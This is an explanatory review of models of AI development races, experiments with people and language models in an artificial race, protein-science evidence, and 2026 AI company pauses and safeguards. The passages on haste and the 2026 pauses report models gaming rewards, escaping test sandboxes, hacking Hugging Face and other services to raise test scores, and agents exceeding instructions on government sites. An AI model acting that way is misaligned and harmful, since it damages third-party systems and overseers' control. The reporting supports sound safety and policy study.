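A state that is behind has only the less advanced technology and must use it at the limit of its knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, this carries an 11% risk of disaster per attempt, compared with 1% for a tied state using a technology of similar power. A laggard gives up if it has little chance of success, but it gambles if it hates losing and still has a reasonable chance. The leader may then act early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the overall risk falls if the laggard catches up.

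Policies that try to hold a hostile rival back, such as export controls, could therefore make it more reckless if they leave it slightly behind, or make it give up if they leave it far behind. Choosing between these outcomes would require knowing the rival's capability and motives very accurately. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap. They prefer institutions that build trust, because in their model lower enmity never increases the lowest achievable risk. In a related paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) study pacts in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard gives up the risky technology.

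### Safety improvements that invite more risk

A safer technology is also more tempting to use. Economists call this risk compensation, and Stafford and colleagues show that it can cancel the benefit of safety research. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. What the two states do depends on the risk of using the most powerful version each can build:

- If the risk is below about 17% per attempt, both states use those versions throughout the race.
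- If it is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits.
- If it is above about 20%, the leader waits too, and the states use only a cautious version if they become tied.

Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely, because two cautious states would then start using a dangerous technology. A further cut from 16% to 5% would make a disaster less likely, because the states would already be using the technology and could not become any less careful.

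Anyone funding safety research should ask whether fear of failure is holding competitors back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major armed forces had avoided for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. Making these weapons somewhat safer might lead governments to field them while they were still very dangerous. If companies already release their strongest models as soon as they can, there is less caution for safety research to reduce.

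### Restraint between firms that can respond

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to pace the development of frontier AI. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would do so without government intervention. Their model lets two firms change speed at any moment in response to each other, whereas each side chooses its level of safety only once in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

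Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold marks how much capability current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disasters strike, which may increase with how far the firm is above the threshold. The danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with that firm's capability. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

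A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Suppose both firms start on the threshold. If they race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If they pace themselves at the speed of safety, it grows at g(α − β). Joint pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth, and in return it removes the hazard. It is at least as profitable as racing if

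effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α in growth, which is more than it would lose if the rival slowed down too. Only racing is stable below the threshold (1 − g)(α − β), only permanent joint pacing is stable above the threshold (1 − g)α, and both are stable in between.

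One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The lower threshold is then (1 − 0.5)(2 − 1) = 0.5, and the upper one is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. With a discount rate r of 3, joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + hazard) and joint pacing 1/(r − g(α − β)), for each unit of present profit:

| Effective hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
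| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

The paper's case falls in the middle row because 0.9 is between 0.5 and 1. Both firms would earn about 16% more by pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. A leader that is 0.1 ahead and slows until a determined rival catches up earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. This is the assurance game again, and here a credible sign that the rival will slow down could be enough to get both firms to pace.

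In the top row, the firms race because the hazard is too small to outweigh the lost profit, but it is still large for everyone else. At a constant hazard of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 33% after one unit of time and approaches 100% if the race never ends. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses, which is a reason to make them liable for damage.

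Faster safety research also helps, since raising g lowers both thresholds. At g = 0.9, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, and an effective hazard of 0.2018 is just enough to make racing unstable. But if capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before the gap grows.

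These results assume that each firm can see its rival's capability. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L before a new model becomes visible to rivals. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. Pacing is impossible at any lag when the hazard is below the lower threshold, and possible at any lag when it is above the upper one. When the hazard is between the two and never exceeds the upper threshold, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

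With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a firm that keeps to the agreed pace advances by 0.30, while one that secretly races advances by 0.61. If models stay hidden for longer than this, a firm gains by cheating even though its rival will eventually retaliate. An outside evaluator with access to internal models could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

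### How much haste comes from the prize

Competitors hurry because they want income sooner, bear only part of the harm they cause, and hope to beat their rivals to a prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much each reason contributes.

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories spend a fixed 5% of their compute on safety research and divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. In the main case, racing laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research, finish the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that best serves their joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and cut that chance to 6%.

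Gan compares the two by asking how much one month's delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule the answer is r, the monthly discount rate, because nobody gains or loses the prize when everyone slows together. A racing laboratory also gives up some of its chance of winning. And since it counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds, where N is the number of laboratories, the reduction must be N times larger to persuade it. The required reduction is

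Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The total is about 8.3% a month:

- 0.25% comes from wanting income sooner.
- 0.50% comes from ignoring the harm to the other laboratories.
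- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

This breakdown attributes almost the whole effect to the prize, but Gan did not measure the prize's influence. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would use 50% of their compute for capability research and then chose κ to produce that figure, so the prize's share is whatever the other two causes leave unexplained.

The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If laboratories first start counting all the harm they cause, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. Because the causes reinforce each other, a policy that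 reduces either the prize or the uncounted harm can lower the risk a lot.

Gan also examines what happens if one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule. Its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

More productive safety research also helps, but the laboratories respond by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. This effect is milder than the reversal that Stafford and colleagues describe, because the risk still falls overall.

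Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In the model, the accord can make each step less dangerous but cannot slow the race, because every company still gains as much by arriving early.

The comparison is more reliable than the exact figures. The 75% starting point is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The common rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of compute. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47%. The model also leaves out income from customers and any harm outside the laboratories.

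### The number of competitors

More competitors usually mean more danger, though the reasons differ between models. In every row of Armstrong and colleagues' results table, the risk was higher with five teams than with two. But they also found that if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

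In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also identify a critical number of firms. Each firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI until the industry exceeds that number, after which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can happen because staying out does not protect a firm from a catastrophe that a rival causes. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. A government that limits access to chips could therefore make the finished system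 more or less dangerous, depending on how many firms there are.

In Gan's model, each laboratory brings its own compute, so adding a laboratory increases the industry's total resources. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at any given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds its own hazard, each may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

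All this favours mergers or joint projects, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances. The models leave out the main drawback of consolidation, that it concentrates power in fewer hands. Mergers in one country would also not remove competition from abroad.

### Where the models disagree

The models' conclusions differ most on openness, partly because the models define it differently. Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues study the effects of rivals learning how capable each side is. Fudenberg and Koh study whether a firm can notice in time that its rival has stopped pacing. Gan considers full publication of research findings. If every laboratory published immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign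 rivals.

These results leave room for a compromise in which an inspector confirms that each company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing which one is ahead. Companies would have the evidence they need to keep to the pace themselves, and close rivals would learn less about when they could gain by cutting corners.

The models also differ on whether voluntary restraint can work. In Gan's model, a pledge to slow down fails because each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot punish a rival that breaks its word. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race can hold firms to a slower pace. A voluntary agreement is therefore more promising where companies can detect cheating quickly and still have time to respond. All six models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly, an assumption that experiments with real people can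 test.

| Model | What it implies for a safeguard | Assumption behind the result | Main contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Reduce enmity and usually the number of teams; be careful about revealing who is ahead | The highest score always wins, and each team chooses its safety once | Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a gap |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Reveal capabilities while luck still matters a lot, and be more careful late in the race | Rivals cannot make agreements or respond to each other | Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder |
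| Stafford and colleagues | Watch hostile laggards that still have a chance; check whether a partial safety gain would encourage use | States can wait for a technology to become safer | Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Consider mergers and limits on resources, after checking how many firms there are | Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety | In Gan's model an extra laboratory brings its own compute, and each may then do less research |
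| Fudenberg and Koh | Start pacing early and let outsiders see internal models | Firms can watch each other and respond, and safety advances at a fixed speed | Gan finds that voluntary pledges on speed do not hold |
| Gan | Bind every laboratory to a limit on speed, since audits alone do not slow the race | Each laboratory keeps one research share throughout, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest | Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sometimes pace themselves without a binding rule |

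## Testing the calculations against what competitors do

The models' assumptions about how competitors behave are hard to check because nobody can run the same AI race with and without rivals. Researchers have instead put people and language models into small artificial races, and two economists have measured how rivalry affects quality in a science where races are common. AI companies have also published accounts of their own accidents and pauses.

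### People in an artificial AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies racing to develop a technology. They paired each participant with another, and in every round both chose at the same moment between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did:

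| Payoff to you | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, the company in front won a prize of 100, and tied companies shared it. The winner, or each tied company, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45% risk.

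In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe end with a total of 59 each. Two that always choose Unsafe average about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. At 60% or 90%, both companies therefore do far better if both always choose Safe. But if a company's rival always chooses Safe, the company wins the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, which raises its expected total from 59 to 99 even when the maximum risk is 90%.

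Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the study, writing down their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, and appetite for risk did not predict Unsafe choices.

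The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these first results. According to the paper's statistics, its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, although one caption gives the opposite result.

### What exploratory findings can show

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players chose Unsafe more often when their rival had just done so. In one of their simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 2.3 times as high. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 70% of the time. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often.

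These findings are exploratory because the researchers chose what to look for after seeing the data. Anyone who tries enough variables and combinations will find some that pass a statistical test by luck. An exploratory result is a good reason to run a new experiment, but it is much weaker evidence than a prediction that came true.

The finding about the rival's last move is the better supported of the two, appearing in all the main regressions that include the variable. In the preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more aggressive throughout, the estimate is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Even a solid association would not prove that one player's haste caused the other's, because the researchers did not control the rival's moves.

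The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is fragile. It is statistically significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). It also applies mainly after both players have chosen Safe. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

The rules of the game may also explain this. A company that finished behind never faced a setback and kept its earnings from each round, so a player with no hope of catching up lost nothing by choosing Unsafe. In a real race, an accident at a company that is behind can hurt that company and everyone else.

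The experiment's design limits what it can show about racing in two ways. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. A setback also hurt only the company that suffered it, whereas much of the danger in the race models comes from harm to others.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself, and compared them with the people in the original experiment. The models differed enormously in how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

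| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but very different behaviour can produce similar averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. Claude Opus 5 produced only two, both beginning with mutual care. It almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

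People did not behave as game theory predicted either. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, the original researchers' model of how strategies spread predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. Participants in the experiment showed no such drop between 60% and 90% risk. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better match by assuming much more random behaviour, but they chose that level of randomness to fit the data.

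Pham and colleagues told the models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Describing the executive as very bold rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17%. The stronger models might do much better. The comparison applies only to these models and prompts, and several of the seven were small, cheap versions.

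The results matter because a company or government might ask an AI system how fast to move. The advice could depend on which model the organisation bought, or on whether someone had described it as bold. If two rivals used the same model, they might both be careful or both rush, and neither would get an independent second opinion.

An AI adviser might also ignore a rival's restraint. In Pham and colleagues' analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, with 48% of the predictive weight. For GPT-5-nano, the rival's last move had 4% of the weight and position in the race had 44%. Offering to slow down would be little use against a competitor that followed such an adviser. Anyone who relies on a model for this kind of decision can at least ask it the same question several times, swapping the sides and changing the description of the client.

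### A real race with a comparison group

Protein science offers better evidence about the effect of competition because its races are real and some of its researchers have little reason to race. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit three-dimensional protein structures. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams often don't know how far their rivals have got. Taking longer can make a structure more accurate but raises the risk of coming second.

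The archive makes it possible to measure both competition and quality. As Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, researchers report when they take their samples to a synchrotron, a machine that produces powerful X-rays, so the records show who was working on the same protein at the same time. The archive also contains standard measures of how detailed each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three of these into an index of quality that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the work.

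Recorded races are only a rough guide to how much competition a team feared. Hill and Stein therefore estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure was likely to attract. They based the estimates on facts scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. A promising protein attracts more rivals, so teams are likely to rush its structure more.

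In a sample of 20,434 newly solved structures, they compared university and industry teams working on proteins with high potential (the 90th percentile) with those working on proteins with low potential (the 10th). The high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A standard deviation measures how much results vary, and on a bell-shaped curve a fall of 0.7 would take an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

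Competition may not explain the whole gap, because promising proteins might also be harder to work with. Controlling for protein size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing popular topics cannot explain it.

The most persuasive check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia whose task is to map many different proteins. They published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, against more than four-fifths for other teams, so they had less to gain from being first. If promising proteins were just harder to map, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen as much as other teams' did. It did fall as potential rose, but much less. Subtracting their decline from that of the other teams leaves a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations, which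 Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They consider this figure conservative because the consortia may also have cared a little about being first.

The comparison is imperfect because the consortia generally chose smaller and less-studied proteins, and the calculation assumes that any hidden difficulty affected both groups equally. A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers in several sciences, and those who thought it more competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

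A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams that lost these races received 21% fewer citations than the winners. So people may cut corners, and quality may fall, even when coming second still brings most of the reward.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The study is good evidence that competitors give up quality for speed, but because this damage could be repaired, it cannot show how they behave when a mistake might be an irreversible catastrophe.

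### Haste at AI companies

The most specific evidence of haste in AI comes from one of the companies, Anthropic. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described problems with the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments, the tasks on which the model practises, faster than its systems could vet them, and some human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. When the company stopped to check, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as being impossible to complete or rewarding cheating.

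Anthropic also tested whether such faults affect how a model behaves. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then ran it through simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. Because only the training differed, this is stronger evidence of cause than anything else the companies have published about these incidents. The experiment shows what poor vetting can do to a model, but leaves open whether competition caused the poor vetting.

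Many employees think competition made their companies hurry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to support an international way to slow AI development. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Signatories see decisions that outsiders do not, but they chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. Their companies also have an interest in the claim, since it makes haste look like a problem only governments can fix.

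### The pauses of 2026

Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without any agreement. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

This led Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own models. It found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and they may have still believed that the systems they attacked were simulated. Days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's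 tests.

OpenAI had a second reason for stopping. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause instead to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

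| 2026 | Company | What prompted the step | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | A model was learning to game its rewards | It discarded three days of training |
| April | Anthropic | Faulty environments were outpacing the checks | All changes to training environments, for about a month |
| July–August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer |
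| August | Anthropic | Claude's access to real systems | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | New incidents involving agents | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days |

These steps take computing power and staff time. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Companies rarely publish such figures. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it paused most new product features. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Mills and Sabin (2026) note that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

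The pauses were also limited. OpenAI kept working on products for customers throughout its first pause, and both companies continued some training. Most of the steps came after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

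### Inference without a comparison case

The pauses refute the simplest version of the race argument, that no company will ever slow down alone, but they do not show that competition has little effect. A company without rivals might have stopped for six months, or checked its environments before using them. It might also have made the same mistakes, because it would still want income sooner and would still not bear all the harm it caused. Nobody has observed a leading AI company without competition, so the published record does not show which would have happened.

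In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may slow down once the danger to their own profits grows. An attack on another company raises that danger because it brings lawsuits, lost customers and official attention. The model is compatible with both the haste and the pauses, so neither confirms it.

The timing of the summer pauses is just as ambiguous. Anthropic may have found it easier to stop because OpenAI had stopped, as the experiment's finding about a rival's last move suggests. Or both companies may have found similar faults in similar systems. Their pauses probably overlapped, in which case neither lost much ground to the other.

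Researchers could do better by copying Hill and Stein's method. If companies kept dated records of how long they tested each model, an outsider could see whether testing got shorter when a rival was about to release something, and could compare those cases with models or features that faced no close competitor. The evaluator METR may be able to collect some of this evidence, because Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks. However, METR's task is to investigate the incidents, not the effect of competition.

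### Which predictions have support

| Prediction of the models | Evidence so far | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors give up quality for speed | Good in protein science, from Hill and Stein; only suggestive for AI companies | Dated testing records from AI companies |
| Haste by one side leads to haste by the other | Suggestive: an exploratory result from Fernández Domingos and Han | A game in which a computer chooses the rival's moves at random |
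| A competitor that is behind takes more risks | Weak: the result changes with the form of the analysis | A game in which the loser can cause accidents too |
| Competitors take more care when they have more to lose | Mixed: no difference between 60% and 90%, and a modest one at 10% | More levels of risk, all planned in advance |
| More competitors bring more danger | None from people, and no steady pattern in Pham and colleagues' races between three to five AI players | Groups of different sizes with the same payoffs |
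| Knowing a rival's capability changes the risk | None: every player could see the rival's position | Some groups with visible positions and some with hidden ones |
| Enmity makes a race more dangerous | None | Varying how much a player loses when the rival wins |

The biggest gaps in testing concern openness and enmity, on which several of the models' recommendations depend. A government that reveals or hides its capabilities because of these models is relying on mathematics that nobody has yet tested on people.

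The 10% group offers a rough check on risk compensation. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 60%. But a company that chose Unsafe in every round at 10% still faced less danger than one that chose it in a fifth of rounds at 60%, and at 60% people chose it far more often than that. The safer technology therefore remained safer overall. This resembles the partial offset in Gan's model more than the complete reversal that Stafford and colleagues found possible.

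### From players and companies to states

Evidence about individuals and companies transfers poorly to governments. The players in the experiment were strangers who could lose only their earnings from a short game, and the protein scientists were competing for credit. A government facing a hostile power may fear for its survival, which could make it accept far greater risks.

Companies are also easier to stop than military programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic answer to customers, investors and courts, and their employees can sign petitions or leave. Both companies changed course within weeks of an accident. The Manhattan Project, which was secret and answered to very few people, carried on after its original reason had disappeared. Anyone who judged a military AI programme by the pauses of 2026 would probably overestimate how readily it would stop.

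A government, however, is responsible for its whole population, so it should count more of the damage from an accident than a company does, provided its leaders believe the danger is real. In September 2026, after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His reason, quoted by Condon, was that "we're leading China by a lot", and he said the country would stay ahead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model uses a large lead to take precautions, whereas Trump treated the lead as something to preserve.

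## Safeguards a country can adopt alone or offer to a rival

A government determined to keep its lead may still take precautions that protect its own people and forces. The payoff table for competitors A and B shows when this makes sense. Haste raised a competitor's payoff by 2, either by putting it ahead or by keeping it from falling behind, and the damage from its own haste lowered its payoff by only 1. If that damage had been 2.5, the competitor would have done better to take care, whatever its rival did.

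A safeguard can last without an agreement if the country that adopts it avoids enough harm to outweigh what it gives up. To judge this, a government needs to know how much it would sacrifice, how much of the protection would go to its own country, and whether a rival could exploit the measure.

### Why armed forces have their own reasons for caution

Military planners may underestimate how much their own technology can hurt them. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, drew on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems to warn that complex and opaque systems such as military AI bring accidents, unintended consequences and sabotage. According to a summary in the University of Oxford's *Technology Roulette*, Danzig thinks it most reasonable to expect such failures, and holds that superiority is "not synonymous with security".

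A faulty weapon often harms its own side first. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

Automated systems on opposing sides can also trigger each other. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), a Washington think tank, compared this danger to flash crashes, in which trading algorithms make share prices fall sharply within minutes. Battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading.

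Danzig's argument justifies a higher estimate in the payoff table for the damage a competitor suffers from its own haste, but it does not prove that the damage exceeds the gain. The argument is most persuasive in peacetime, when accidents kill people and destroy equipment and haste wins no battles. A government losing a war may accept a much higher risk. Danzig also expects powerful technologies to spread to users with weaker safety standards, so even a careful country remains exposed to other people's accidents.

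### Ranking the measures

Protecting a model's weights against theft is the easiest measure to justify. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it and can remove its protections against misuse. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack them, from bribing employees to breaking into the data centre. Strong security slows researchers down, because fewer people can reach the weights and every transfer needs checking, but the developer gets most of the benefit and a rival almost none. Security does not reduce the risk of accidents inside the laboratory, and it can hide them from outsiders.

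Requiring human authorisation is a greater disadvantage for weapons that must act quickly. A nuclear power whose submarines can retaliate days after an attack loses little by requiring a person to approve every launch. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and an enemy could exploit the approval requirement by attacking faster than the crew can act. For such weapons, commanders can instead decide in advance where, when and against what the system may fire. Human approval is also not an effective safeguard if the person sees only the machine's recommendation and has no time to question it.

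Testing before deployment takes time, which rivals can use to catch up. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. But testing also helps a developer learn what its model can do before releasing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded from further tests that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability, a level that requires stronger safeguards.

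Testing a model just before public release can be too late. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked Hugging Face while they were still being tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards for each stage. The company confines models to sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when the public gets access.

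Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and widening access as problems are found. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. Before the largest came out, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own model of the same size. Staging lets defenders fix weaknesses before attackers get the model, but only until someone else releases an equivalent. The developer also loses customers, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

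Nobody has measured the benefits and drawbacks of these safeguards on a common scale, so the order below is a judgement. The safeguards most likely to stay in place without an agreement come first.

| Measure | Safety cost | Protection for the party that adopts it | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Moderate: slower research | High: the lead is harder to steal | Almost nothing |
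| Human approval for nuclear launches | Low if retaliation can wait | High: fewer mistaken or unauthorised launches | Little |
| Testing, including before internal use | Weeks or months, plus computing power | High for faults that would hit the developer, lower for harm to others | Time to catch up |
| Staged release | Lost customers | Moderate: early users find faults | Customers |
| Human approval for every shot in fast defence | High | Mixed: fewer mistakes but slower defence | A chance to attack faster than people can respond |

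A government can move a measure up the ranking. For example, if it makes companies liable for damage, testing protects them from lawsuits as well as accidents. The government can also pay for security that a company would find too expensive.

### Promises that lapse if a rival does not match them

Some companies have tried to reduce the cost of acting alone by attaching a condition to their promises. They publish safety frameworks, documents that set danger levels for their models and describe the safeguards each level requires. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to:

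- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

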